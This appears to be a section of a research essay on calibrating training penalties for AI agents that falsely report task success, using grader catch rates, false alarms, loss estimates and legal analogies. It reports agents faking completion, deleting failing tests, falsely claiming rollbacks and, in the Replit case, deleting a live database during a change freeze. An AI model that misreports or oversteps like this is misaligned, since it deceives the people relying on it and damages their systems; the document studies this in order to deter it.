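Runs falsely reported as complete reviews missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that opened every file. Runs reported as incomplete missed even more, but the reader knew from the report that part of the review remained. After a false claim of completeness, the reader has no reason to look for the remaining defects.

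A designer could use these rates to estimate *L*. Suppose that one in five reviewed projects contains a serious defect, and that missing it does 60 times as much harm as a good review does good. After an honest report of a gap, someone finishes the review and still misses about 32% of defects. After a false claim, 58% are missed. The difference is 26 percentage points, so *L* = 0.2 × 0.26 × 60 ≈ 3.1. Using the full 58% would give 7.0, which is too high because it includes defects that a complete review also misses.

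The difference may not be entirely due to the unread files, because the types of run were spread unevenly over the five tasks and some tasks had defects that were harder to find. But agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and only 1.8% of the others, so incomplete reading clearly matters a lot.

The other number needed is *L*, the loss from a missed defect, and the best-known figures for it are weak. The popular rule that a fault costs a hundred times more to fix after release goes back to Barry Boehm's work on large projects in the 1970s and early 1980s, when releasing a correction was much slower and more expensive than it is now. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, a later paper by Menzies and colleagues, examined 171 software projects and found no evidence that issues generally took longer to resolve the later they were dealt with. But it measured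 developers' time on fixes, not the harm to users in the meantime. A company's own records of past faults are a better source for *L* than a general multiplier.

### Incidents with a reported cost

The best-known incident of a coding agent making false statements probably involved Replit's agent in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had caught the agent in half-truths before the deletion.

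The lasting damage seems to have been much smaller than the headlines suggest, although an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) mentions permanent data loss. LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin says that a rollback worked after he had been told it was impossible. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes Replit's chief executive as saying that the company had backups.

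The incident is also a poor basis for estimating *L*. Most of the harm came from the deletion, which would have been just as harmful if the agent had reported it truthfully. The false statement about the rollback reported failure, not success. It could still have been very harmful, since Lemkin might have given up on data he could recover.

In a broader collection, Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 safety failures of coding agents from public issue reports and rated 326 of them (60%) high or critical. Financial loss occurred in 48. Their three labels for misreporting (deception, fabrication and false assurance) appear 189 times, though one incident can carry several labels.

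One of their cases resembles the bug-fix example. A developer told an agent to add code to a live system without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then falsely claimed to have undone the change. The developer lost several hours and had to do an emergency rollback. However, the agent had separately added an incompatible library that crashed the system, so the false claim accounts for only part of the loss.

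Ordinary sessions look much milder. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something an agent had done. About 23% involved inaccurate reports, and the rest were other problems, such as ignored instructions. They sorted all the episodes by damage:

| Damage | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Lost effort or trust only | 90.50% |
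| Damage to a system, easily reversed | 8.44% |
| Damage to a system, hard to reverse | 0.07% (11 episodes) |
| None, or not observable | 0.99% |

The gap between 60% severe and less than 9% with any system damage is mostly due to selection. People file public reports about serious failures, so an *L* based on issue reports would be too high. Session logs include small annoyances but leave out every false claim the developer never noticed, and *L* is supposed to describe those claims. The severity labels are also uncertain, because they were assigned by a language model that agreed with human experts on only 64% of a test sample.

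### Rare losses that dominate the average

Very rare disasters can account for most of *D*. If, for illustration, lost effort counts as a loss of 1, easily reversed damage as 10 and hard-to-reverse damage as 1,000, the shares in the table above give an average loss of about 2.4. The 11 worst episodes out of 16,118 contribute 28% of it. If hard-to-reverse damage counts as 10,000 instead, the average rises to about 8.6 and those 11 episodes contribute 80%.

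A sample of past false claims will usually miss rare, large losses. At a rate of 11 in 16,118, a sample of 500 has a 71% chance of containing none. The average loss would then look low and stable because it omits the losses that matter most.

It is safer to estimate rare losses separately, as the probability times the size of the loss, and add the result to *D*. When a sample of *n* cases contains no disasters, 3/*n* is a rough 95% upper limit on their rate. For 500 cases, the limit is 0.6%. At that rate, disasters that each lose the principal 1,000 units would add 6 units to *D*, more than the whole *D* of 4 in the bug-fix example.

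Because the loss is so uncertain, limiting it may be more effective than trying to estimate it. After the database incident, Replit announced that it would separate its development databases from live ones and improve its rollback features, according to SFist (2025). Measures like these reduce the largest losses whether or not the agent reports honestly, which also makes *D* easier to estimate.

### Losses without an obvious price

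Some losses, such as user frustration, aren't financial. Yang and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 40% of the messages users wrote while dealing with a false report, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Leaving out the first complaint in each case only lowered the figure to 31%. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably with software that still didn't work rather than with the report.

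Lost trust is easy to leave out because it has no invoice, but it can be estimated from the extra checking it causes. If relying on one false bug fix makes a developer spend ten more minutes on each of the next 30 reports, that is five hours, or 10 units, which is more than all the other losses combined. Including it would raise *L* from 7 to 17 and *D* from 4 to 9.

Strictly, *D* covers only what the principal loses, but the principal can choose to include an estimate of the harm to outsiders. For example, a customer who waits weeks for a refund may miss a bill, and the shop may never hear about it. A shop that cares about its customers can count such losses too.

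When itemising isn't possible, a designer can ask the people who bear the loss how many working fixes would make up for relying on one that didn't work. The answer is an estimate of *L* in the right units. The spread of answers across people indicates how uncertain *L* is.

### One value or one per type of task

Using a single *D* for all tasks is simple, but it may not fit any of them. If half of the training tasks are bug fixes and half are refunds, the average *D* is 11.5, which is almost three times the *D* for bug fixes and about 40% below the *D* for refunds.

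Designers usually know what type of task they are training on, so they can use several values. But each value needs its own evidence, and with dozens of types, most estimates would rest on a handful of cases. A few broad groups are enough if they separate tasks where *u* or *L* differs a lot. Tasks could be split by whether anyone downstream would notice a failure and whether the work affects anything outside the principal's own systems. In Tang and colleagues' data, 5 of the 11 hard-to-reverse episodes affected external systems, compared with about 3% of the easily reversed ones.

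Stakes can also vary within a group. A missing refund of $2,000 will probably do more damage than one of $20, so a shop that handles both might use separate values for small and large refunds.

### When the estimates are wrong

The table below recalculates *D* for both examples after changing one input at a time.

| Change | *D* for the bug fix | *D* for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 19 |
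| *L* halved | 2.25 | 9.55 |
| *L* doubled | 7.5 | 37.9 |
| *c* halved | 3.75 | 18.95 |
| *c* doubled | 4.5 | 19.1 |
| *u* halved | 2.5 | 10 |
| *u* raised to 1 | 7 | 21 |

If *L* is wrong by a factor of two, *D* is wrong by nearly as much, because *uL* makes up 88% of *D* for the bug fix and more than 99% for the refund. Doubling *c* barely changes *D*, yet *c* is the best-measured quantity and there are almost no measurements of *L*. A designer's time is therefore better spent finding out what happened after people relied on false claims than timing corrections more precisely.

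An estimate of *L* can easily be off by a factor of two, because it depends heavily on late discoveries, lost trust and rare disasters. It makes sense to use a range in the penalty calculation as well as the central value, such as 2.25 to 7.5 around 4 for the bug fix and 9.55 to 37.9 around 19 for the refund.

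## Calculating the penalty from the loss and the grader's accuracy

Once *D* and *d* have values, the penalty can be calculated with simple algebra, but the answer depends on the penalty's aim. One defensible aim is to make a knowing fake receive less reward than an honest failure report. Another is to make the average reward for a false claim as bad as the principal's average loss, which requires a much larger penalty. The grader's false alarms limit how large the penalty can get before doing the work is no longer worthwhile.

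### The deterrence minimum and the loss-tracking penalty

With the rewards already defined, a false claim earns on average

(1 − *d*) × 1 − *d* × *P* = (1 − *d*) − *dP*

An honest failure report earns *h*, so a knowing fake pays less than honesty when

(1 − *d*) − *dP* < *h*

*P* > (1 − *d* − *h*)/*d*

The right-hand side is the deterrence minimum. At that penalty, a fake and an honest report earn the same reward on average, so the penalty in training has to be a little higher. If *h* is larger than the miss rate 1 − *d*, the minimum is negative, and a fake earns less than an honest report even without a penalty. For example, at *d* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.2, a fake earns 0.1 on average under a pass-or-fail reward, while an honest report earns 0.2.

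The loss-tracking penalty sets the average reward for a false claim equal to minus *D*:

(1 − *d*) − *dP* = −*D*

*P* = (1 + *D*)/*d* − 1

For the bug fix, with *D* = 4 and *d* = 0.8, the penalty is 5/0.8 − 1 = 5.25. Out of five fakes, the grader catches four and subtracts 21 points in total, and the fifth earns 1. The sum is −20, or −4 per fake, which matches the company's loss.

The table shows both penalties with *h* = 0.

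| Catch rate *d* | Deterrence minimum | Loss tracking, bug fix (*D* = 4) | Loss tracking, refund (*D* = 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 24 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 49 | 199 |

The smallest penalty that deters faking is the same for both tasks because it depends only on what the agent can gain, and a fake that the grader misses earns one point in either task. The penalty that tracks the loss is well above this minimum even when the grader catches every fake.

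Uncertainty about *D* usually affects the penalty more than uncertainty about *d*. In the audit example from the section on graders, the catch rate could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.90, which puts the bug-fix penalty between 4.6 and 6.7. Halving *L* lowers that penalty to 3.1, and doubling *L* raises it to 9.6. For the refund, the penalty ranges from 21 to 30 across the same catch rates, and from 12 to 48 when *L* is halved or doubled.

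*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for a case where one AI agent audits another. A trading agent gains *V* if a risk manager approves a proposal that breaks the rules, and loses *L* if an audit exposes it. With *V* = 1 and *L* = *P*, the condition for honesty is the deterrence minimum with *h* = 0, apart from an extra term for the resources used to write each report. Similarly, if training also deducts reward for the time or words an agent uses, and faking uses less of either, the minimum has to rise by the difference in deductions divided by *d*. The paper's experiment is weak evidence for the formula, because the agents were GPT-4.1 models following prompts and the rate of bad approvals stayed low at every audit intensity. The size of the expected penalty may therefore have had little effect on that rate.

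### The same problem in law and economics

Economists have studied penalties for offences that often go undetected since the eighteenth century, and the modern literature starts with a 1968 article by Gary Becker. Becker distinguishes the same two aims in the reprint, *Crime and Punishment* (1974). If the state only wanted to deter offences, it could make the punishment exceed the offender's gain, and if it wanted the punishment to fit the crime, it could set the punishment equal to the harm. In both cases he assumes that the state catches nearly everyone, and he objects that both policies ignore the costs of catching and punishing people.

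When the chance of detection is well below 1, the standard rule is that the best fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) trace this rule to Jeremy Bentham. If an offence does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch a quarter of offenders, the fine should be $4,000, so that offenders pay $1,000 on average.

To compare this with a training penalty, it helps to count everything that a caught agent gives up. It loses the point it would have kept and a further *P*, so its "fine" is 1 + *P*. The two answers then become

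- deterrence minimum: 1 + *P* = (1 − *h*)/*d*
- loss tracking: 1 + *P* = (1 + *D*)/*d*

The deterrence minimum is the agent's gain divided by the chance of detection. The loss-tracking penalty is the harm divided by that same chance, with the harm set at 1 + *D* instead of the *D* that the legal rule would use.

The extra 1 is needed because the point of reward for a fake that the grader misses benefits nobody, so the penalty has to cancel that point as well as cover the loss. Polinsky and Shavell, by contrast, include the offender's gain in social welfare, so under their rule a person should commit the offence if it benefits them more than it harms others. They note that leaving out such gains would make more acts undesirable and the best sanctions higher. With a fine of only *D*/*d*, a false claim with a *D* of 0.5 would earn 0.5 on average, and training would favour it over an honest report.

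The law can punish a dangerous act itself or wait until harm occurs. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a firm stores chemicals in a substandard tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. The state could fine the firm $10 million after a spill or $1 million for using the tank. A training penalty has to work like the $1 million fine. Nobody relies on a fake bug fix in a training episode, so the designer has no actual loss to measure and has to base the penalty on the average loss that such a claim would cause in real use.

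### Penalties based on harm and penalties based on gain

In principle, any penalty above the deterrence minimum is enough for an agent that knows it has failed. One reason to set the penalty higher is what happens when an estimate is wrong.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, compared sanctions equal to the offender's gain with sanctions equal to the harm. If someone gains $1,000 from an act and the court estimates the gain at $950, a gain-based sanction leaves a profit of $50, so the person goes ahead whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A harm-based sanction would deter them in either case, even if the court misjudged the harm quite badly.

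They illustrate this with a million people whose gains and harms vary independently between $1 and $100. If courts can be wrong by up to $1 about either amount, total welfare falls by 32% under gain-based sanctions and by less than 1% under harm-based ones. When the error about harm can reach $25, welfare under harm-based sanctions falls by only 4%.

In training, nobody can misjudge the agent's gain, because the designer chose it. But the designer has to estimate the catch rate, and an overestimate does the same damage. Suppose that the estimate is 0.8 and the true rate is 0.7. At the deterrence minimum of 0.25, a fake earns

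0.3 − 0.7 × 0.25 = +0.125

so faking pays. At the loss-tracking penalty of 5.25, it earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 5.25 ≈ −3.4.

More generally, a penalty *P* deters a knowing fake as long as the true catch rate is above (1 − *h*)/(1 + *P*). With *h* = 0 and an estimated catch rate of 0.8, the limits are:

| Penalty | Knowing fakes still lose if the true catch rate is above |
|---|---|
| Deterrence minimum (0.25) | 0.80 |
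| Loss tracking, bug fix (5.25) | 0.16 |
| Loss tracking, refund (24) | 0.04 |

The same limits apply to particular kinds of fake. A grader with an average catch rate of 0.8 may catch nearly every fake that leaves an error message but only 30% of those that leave none. An agent that keeps trying different approaches will tend to find the fakes that leave no error message. A penalty set at the deterrence minimum for the average catch rate would reward these fakes, but the bug-fix penalty of 5.25 would still deter them.

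The 32% figure comes from setting the sanction exactly at the estimated gain, where any underestimate makes the act profitable, so it shouldn't count as proof that a penalty has to track the loss. Polinsky and Shavell suggest charging the gain plus a safety margin as a compromise. This would deter most people while keeping sanctions below the harm, which matters because sanctions are expensive to impose. They cite a study in which injury lawsuits not involving car accidents generated almost a dollar of legal costs per dollar of liability.

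A reward designer can do something similar by calculating the deterrence minimum from a deliberately pessimistic catch rate. If the estimated catch rate is 0.8 but the grader might miss some kinds of fake 80% of the time, the designer could use *d* = 0.2 and get a penalty of 4. This avoids estimating *D*, the least certain number in the calculation. But it sets the same penalty for a false refund claim and a false bug fix, even if the losses are very different.

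### Why bigger fakes should cost more

Someone who has decided to break the law can often still choose how much harm to do. If kidnapping and murder carried the same sentence, a kidnapper would have less reason to keep the victim alive. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) credits the term to George Stigler.

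An agent that cannot fix a bug may also have several ways to fake success. It could submit a repair that doesn't work and call it finished. It could also delete the failing test and report that all tests pass, which does more harm because the company loses a test that would have caught later faults too. Suppose that *D* is 4 for the first fake and 9 for the second, and that the grader catches 80% of the first kind and 50% of the second. With a single penalty of 5.25, the average rewards are

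- faulty repair: 0.2 − 0.8 × 5.25 = −4.0
- deleted test: 0.5 − 0.5 × 5.25 ≈ −2.1

An honest report earns 0, which is more than either fake earns on average. But while the agent still fakes some of the time, the more harmful fake has the higher average reward of the two, so training could shift the remaining fakes toward it. A separate penalty for deleting a test, set to track the loss, would be (1 + 9)/0.5 − 1 = 19. This lowers the average reward for that fake to −9, below that of the less harmful one.

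A penalty that tracks the loss produces marginal deterrence automatically, as Polinsky and Shavell point out for fines, because an offender who does more harm pays more on average. In their example, a polluter who dumps five gallons instead of one, at $100 of harm per gallon, should expect to pay $500 instead of $100. The deterrence minimum doesn't produce marginal deterrence, because if each kind of fake carries its own minimum penalty, every kind earns the same as an honest report.

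Separate penalties work only if the grader can tell the kinds apart. If it can't, the designer can at least set a different penalty for each type of task.

### Owning up and covering up

A reward scheme that responds to an agent's own report closely resembles laws that ask offenders to report themselves. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a person who has done something harmful can report it and pay a fixed amount, or stay silent and risk a larger fine. The person reports if the fixed amount is no more than the average fine for staying silent. For example, if silence carries a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, the average is $100, so a person would report and pay $99. The law then deters the harmful act almost as well as it would without self-reporting, and the authorities save the cost of investigating people who confess.

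When there are several possible offences, the best scheme in their model imposes the largest possible penalty for lying and no further penalty on someone who reports truthfully and has paid the fixed charge. The penalty for lying has no downside in that model because examinations are accurate and everyone tells the truth, so nobody incurs it.

An honest failure report differs from a confession because the agent has misled nobody. The agent left the task undone and already earns less reward than it would have for succeeding. That difference gives it an incentive to do the work, so an honest report needs no further penalty.

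*Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford, 1987) models a firm that always pays a fine on any excess pollution it reports. If it under-reports and the authorities find out, it pays the fine on the unreported pollution plus an extra penalty. In this model, raising the fine on reported pollution reduces pollution but tends to increase under-reporting.

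A negative reward for honest failure would have the same side effect. At a catch rate of 0.8, lowering *h* from 0 to −0.5 raises the minimum penalty needed to deter faking from 0.25 to 0.875. At a catch rate of 0.2, the minimum rises from 4 to 6.5. A designer who punishes honest failure so that the agent tries harder therefore has to punish fakes more as well.

Harford also found that when the fine is a constant amount per unit of pollution, and a firm reports part of its excess, the penalty for under-reporting affects how much it reports but not how much it pollutes. The reward scheme works the same way if there are no false alarms. Doing the work then earns 1 − *h* more than honestly reporting failure, whatever the value of *P*, so raising the penalty discourages faking but doesn't increase the incentive to do the work instead of reporting failure.

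### A worked case: the False Claims Act

Under the US False Claims Act, people and companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment to the federal government are normally liable for three times the government's damages, plus a fixed penalty per claim. A court may reduce the multiple to as little as double if the claimant discloses everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation, cooperates fully, and comes forward before any legal action has begun and without knowing of an investigation.

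Suppose that a contractor bills the government $100,000 for work it never did. If nobody finds out, it gains $100,000. If the government finds out, the contractor pays $300,000 and is $200,000 worse off than if it had never sent the bill. Measured in units of the gain, it earns 1 when missed and −2 when caught, so *P* = 2. This is the deterrence minimum for a catch rate of one in three:

(1 − 1/3)/(1/3) = 2

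If the government catches fewer than a third of such claims, triple damages alone don't make this fraud unprofitable. Fixed penalties, legal costs and the threat of criminal charges add to the deterrent.

A contractor who has already submitted the claim pays an average of *d* × $300,000 by staying silent and at least $200,000 by disclosing promptly, so disclosure is cheaper only if *d*, the chance of getting caught, exceeds two in three. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, a contractor with a 40% chance of getting caught should pay just under $120,000 for disclosing. Judged on damages alone, the discount for disclosure looks too small for frauds that are hard to detect.

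The closest equivalent for an agent is withdrawing its own false claim. If it does so before the episode ends, nobody has relied on the claim, and the grader can treat the corrected report as honest. If training allows later corrections, their reward should be below *h*, so that faking and correcting later scores worse than reporting the failure honestly at first. It should also be above the average reward for an uncorrected fake. For the bug fix at a catch rate of 0.8, the reward for a later correction can be anywhere between −4 and 0.

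The Act also covers people who deliberately avoid learning the truth or recklessly disregard it. A reward that penalises false claims regardless of what the agent knew goes further and penalises innocent mistakes too.

### Where the comparison with law breaks down

A law can deter people who have never broken it, because they know the penalty. Polinsky and Shavell note that deterrence depends on the probability and size of the sanction that people perceive, which may differ from the real ones. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a penalty mostly changes a model's behaviour through episodes in which the model fakes success and the grader catches it. A penalty of 199 that the grader almost never applies may therefore change behaviour very little, even if the average penalty is large enough in theory. Models can also have beliefs about what a grader rewards, as the experiment by Højmark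 and colleagues showed, but a designer can't count on those beliefs being right.

Becker famously argues that if offenders care only about the average sanction, the state can save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few very harshly. The equivalent in training would be a cheap grader with a low catch rate and an enormous penalty. The formulas permit this, but the agent would have few caught fakes to learn from, and each false alarm would do a lot of damage.

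Unlike a legal penalty, a training penalty also stops applying when training ends. A shop's support agent loses no points for telling a real customer that it issued a refund when it didn't. Its honesty then depends on what it learned, so a penalty that deters faking during training doesn't guarantee honest reports on unfamiliar tasks.

### False alarms put a ceiling on the penalty

So far only fakes have paid the penalty. But a grader also flags some true claims, and each of those costs the agent *P* as well. The average reward for a true success claim is

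(1 − *f*) − *fP*

Doing the work has to earn more than giving up and honestly reporting failure, which gives a ceiling:

*P* < (1 − *f* − *h*)/*f*

Above that level, the agent earns more by leaving a task undone and saying so than by completing it. Training could then teach the agent to report failure on nearly every task, including ones it could solve. Polinsky and Shavell describe a similar effect in law, where the risk of being wrongly punished leads some people to avoid useful activities, such as driving, that expose them to it.

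The ceiling is above the deterrence minimum whenever *f* is smaller than *d* and *h* is below 1. So any grader that flags false claims more often than true ones leaves some room for a penalty that deters fakes without making work unprofitable. Loss tracking needs more than that. Putting its formula under the ceiling gives

(1 + *D*)/*d* − 1 < (1 − *h*)/*f* − 1

*f*/*d* < (1 − *h*)/(1 + *D*)

If *h* = 0.2, *f* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.4, then *f*/*d* = 0.05. The limit is 0.8/5 = 0.16 for the bug fix and 0.8/20 = 0.04 for the refund.

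| | Bug fix | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence minimum | 1 | 1 |
| Loss-tracking penalty | 11.5 | 49 |
| Ceiling | 39 | 39 |
| Average reward for a true claim under loss tracking | 0.75 | 0 |
| Reward for an honest failure report | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Basing the penalty on the loss works for the bug fix but not for the refund. With a penalty of 49, an agent that really issues refunds earns an average reward of 0, because the grader wrongly flags 2% of them as faked. An agent that never tries and honestly reports this earns 0.2.

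The condition depends on the ratio of false alarms to catches, so a grader that catches more fakes isn't necessarily better. Advani's text classifier had a ratio of about 0.03 when it flagged 5% of claims, 0.08 at 10% and 0.17 at 20%. Only the 5% setting stays under the refund's limit of 0.04, but it misses about half of the fakes. The other two catch more but flag so many true claims that, under a loss-tracking penalty, giving up would be the better choice.

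If the grader can't meet the condition, the designer can settle for a smaller penalty. At *P* = 19, a true refund claim scores an average of 0.98 − 0.02 × 19 = 0.60, and a false one scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 19 = −7. The penalty no longer reflects the full loss, but knowingly faking completion still scores much worse than honestly reporting failure. In *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring*, Salas (2019) reaches a related conclusion about monitoring people, that penalising detected lies improves behaviour even where the rules can't make everyone truthful.

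Improving the grader is usually the better remedy when possible. If the refund grader looked up the payment and had a catch rate of 0.99 and a false alarm rate of 0.005, *f*/*d* would be about 0.005. The loss-tracking penalty would fall to 19.2, and the average reward for a true claim would be 0.90.

False alarms also make up a growing share of all flags as the agent becomes more honest. In the audit example, about 70% of flags were correct. If training reduces the share of false claims from 7% to 0.5%, only about 13% of the same grader's flags are correct. Kaplow and Shavell note that in the extreme case, where every wrongdoer confesses, everyone punished for lying is innocent. A penalty that seemed acceptable at the start of training can then fall mostly on true claims, although the expected penalty per true claim stays the same as long as *f* does.

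### Raising the reward for claims that pass

The ceiling exists because the success reward is fixed at 1, while false alarms keep reducing what a true claim earns on average. The designer can compensate by paying more for every claim that the grader doesn't flag. Call that reward *R*. The aim is for a true claim to average 1 again and a false claim to average −*D*:

(1 − *f*)*R* − *fP* = 1

(1 − *d*)*R* − *dP* = −*D*

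Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (*d* − *f*)(*R* + *P*) = 1 + *D*, so

*R* + *P* = (1 + *D*)/(*d* − *f*)

The first equation can also be written as *R* = 1 + *f*(*R* + *P*), which gives

*R* = 1 + *f*(1 + *D*)/(*d* − *f*)

For the refund with *d* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.02, *R* + *P* = 20/0.38 ≈ 52.6, so *R* ≈ 2.05 and *P* ≈ 50.6. A true claim averages 0.98 × 2.05 − 0.02 × 50.6 ≈ 1, so it is again better to do the work than to give up. A false claim averages 0.6 × 2.05 − 0.4 × 50.6 ≈ −19.

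The difference *d* − *f* measures how well the grader separates false claims from true ones. It also appears in Kaplow and Shavell's analysis of mistaken examinations, where deterrence is proportional to one minus the sum of the two error rates. With a miss rate of 1 − *d* and a false alarm rate of *f*, that quantity equals *d* − *f*. When *d* equals *f*, flags carry no information, and no choice of *R* and *P* can separate fakes from real work.

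Just above that point the correction still works on average, but the individual rewards become extremely noisy. A true claim earns *R* most of the time and −*P* now and then. The standard deviation, which measures how far single rewards typically fall from their average, is

√(*f*(1 − *f*)) × (1 + *D*)/(*d* − *f*)

The table shows how it grows as *d* approaches a false alarm rate of 0.02. In every row, a true claim averages 1.

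| Catch rate *d* | Bug fix: *R* | *P* | Standard deviation | Refund: *R* | *P* | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.13 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 24 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.26 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 51 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 60 | 8.8 | 6 | 244 | 35 |
| 0.03 | 11 | 489 | 70 | 41 | 1,959 | 280 |

With a reasonable grader, most of this noise comes from the large penalty, not the correction. The correction raises the refund's standard deviation from 7.0 to 7.4 at *d* = 0.4, but triples it at *d* = 0.03.

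The noise mainly obscures the incentive to do the work. At *d* = 0.4, a true refund claim earns 20 points more on average than a false one, which is large compared with the standard deviation of 7.4. But it earns only 0.8 points more than an honest failure report when *h* = 0.2. Measuring the average reward for true claims with a standard error of half that gap would take about 340 of them. For the bug fix, it would take about 21.

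The correction also depends on an accurate false-alarm rate, *f*. In the refund example, each extra percentage point of false alarms lowers the average reward for a true claim by about 0.53. If the designer assumes 2% and the actual rate is 4%, the average reward for a true claim falls slightly below zero, and giving up is again the better choice. Designers can easily underestimate *f* by this much when flagged claims are rare or the labels are disputed.

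Raising *R* also increases the reward for every fake the grader misses. The formula accounts for this on average, but an agent may find a kind of fake that the grader never catches. With a success reward of *R* = 1, such a fake earns 0.8 more than an honest failure report. With *R* = 2.05, it earns 1.85 more, and increasing *P* can't offset this because the grader never applies the penalty to it.

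## What the penalty asks of an agent that is unsure whether it succeeded

An agent often finishes a task without knowing whether it succeeded. For example, a coding agent may not have tested its fix on the input that triggered the bug. The rewards determine how sure the agent must be before claiming success has a higher expected reward than reporting failure.

### The confidence threshold

Let *p* be the chance that the work succeeded, given everything the agent has seen. Suppose that a false claim earns −*D* on average, as it does under a loss-tracking penalty, and that there are no false alarms. A success claim then earns on average

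*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *D*

An honest failure report earns *h*, so claiming success pays better when

*p* > (*h* + *D*)/(1 + *D*)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. With *h* = 0, it is 4/5 = 0.80 for the bug fix and 19/20 = 0.95 for the refund. At 0.80 confidence, four out of five bug-fix claims are true and earn 4 points in total, and the fifth is false and loses 4.

An agent below the threshold doesn't have to say that its repair failed, since the repair may have worked. Saying that it couldn't confirm the fix also counts as an honest failure report.

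With *h* = 0, the threshold is also the right one for the principal, who gains 1 from a true claim and loses *D* from a false one. On average, the company gains from claims that are more than 80% likely to be true and loses from the rest. Raising *h* to 0.2 makes the agent slightly more cautious than is best for the principal, with thresholds of 0.84 and 0.96.

False alarms raise the threshold too. If a true claim earns only *A* on average, the threshold becomes (*h* + *D*)/(*A* + *D*). With the weak grader from the previous section (*d* = 0.4, *f* = 0.02) and *h* = 0.2, *A* is 0.75 for the bug fix, so the threshold rises from 0.84 to 0.88. For the refund, *A* is 0 and the threshold is 19.2/19, which is more than 1, so no level of confidence is high enough to justify claiming success.

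### Why deterring knowing fakes isn't enough

One objection to tracking the loss is that a penalty just above the deterrence minimum already stops knowing fakes. But such a penalty has almost no effect on an agent that is merely unsure. For any penalty *P* and catch rate *d*, the confidence threshold is

1 − (1 − *h*)/(*d*(1 + *P*))

At the deterrence minimum, *d*(1 + *P*) equals 1 − *h*, so the threshold is 0. An agent with any chance of having succeeded then does better by claiming success than by reporting failure. If a bug fix has a 30% chance of working, claiming success earns the agent an average of 0.3, while the company loses an average of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 = 2.5.

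The table shows the threshold for several penalties with *h* = 0.

| Penalty | Threshold at *d* = 0.8 | Threshold at *d* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (deterrence minimum at *d* = 0.8) | 0 | None: even knowing fakes pay |
| 1 | 0.38 | None: even knowing fakes pay |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5.25 (loss tracking, bug fix, at *d* = 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 24 (loss tracking, refund, at *d* = 0.8) | 0.95 | 0.90 |

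A designer who assumes a pessimistic catch rate of 0.2 might choose a penalty of 4. That penalty works fairly well for the bug fix if the true rate is 0.8. It is too low for the refund, where the agent would claim success at 75% confidence although the shop needs 95%.

To see what a wrong threshold costs, suppose that an agent attempts 100 tasks whose chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that it judges each chance correctly. The principal's total gain, in units of one true success, is:

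| Agent claims success above | Bug fixes | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −150 | −900 |
| 0.50 | −12.5 | −200 |
| 0.75 | 9.4 | −37.5 |
| 0.80 | 10 | −20 |
| 0.95 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

In this illustration, setting the threshold too low can do far more damage than setting it too high, which is a reason to round an uncertain *D* up. But this depends on how the chances of success are spread across tasks. If every bug fix had a 90% chance of working, an agent with the refund's threshold would never claim success, and the company would miss an average gain of 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 per task.

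### Adding a constant or changing the scale

A reward scheme doesn't need negative numbers to produce a given threshold. Write *T* for the reward for a true claim, *H* for an honest failure report and *F* for the average reward for a false claim. The threshold is

(*H* − *F*)/(*T* − *F*)

Adding the same constant to all three rewards doesn't change the threshold, because both differences stay the same. Multiplying all three by the same positive number doesn't change it either, because that number multiplies both differences and cancels. For example, adding 1 to each of the rewards (1, 0, −1), listed in the order *T*, *H*, *F*, and halving the results gives (1, 0.5, 0), so both schemes have a threshold of 0.5.

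The bug-fix rewards (1, 0, −4) are likewise equivalent to (1, 0.8, 0). If a false claim earns 0, a seemingly generous reward of 0.8 for reporting failure creates the same incentives as a reward of 0 combined with an average loss of 4 for a false claim.

With an imperfect grader, the designer has to convert each reward, not just the averages. At a catch rate of 0.8, the original scheme gives 1 for an unflagged claim, 0 for a failure report and −5.25 for a flagged claim. Adding 4 and dividing by 5 turns these into 1, 0.8 and −0.25. If the designer rounded the −0.25 to zero, a false claim would earn 0.2 on average and the threshold would fall to 0.75.

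The conversion also has to cover every deduction and every other way an episode can end, such as running out of time. For example, a deduction of 0.05 for running a test becomes 0.01 in the rescaled version.

### The same rule in question answering

Kalai and colleagues propose this kind of threshold for tests of language models. The model would be told to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *D* = *t*/(1 − *t*) and *h* = 0, the threshold formula gives *t*.

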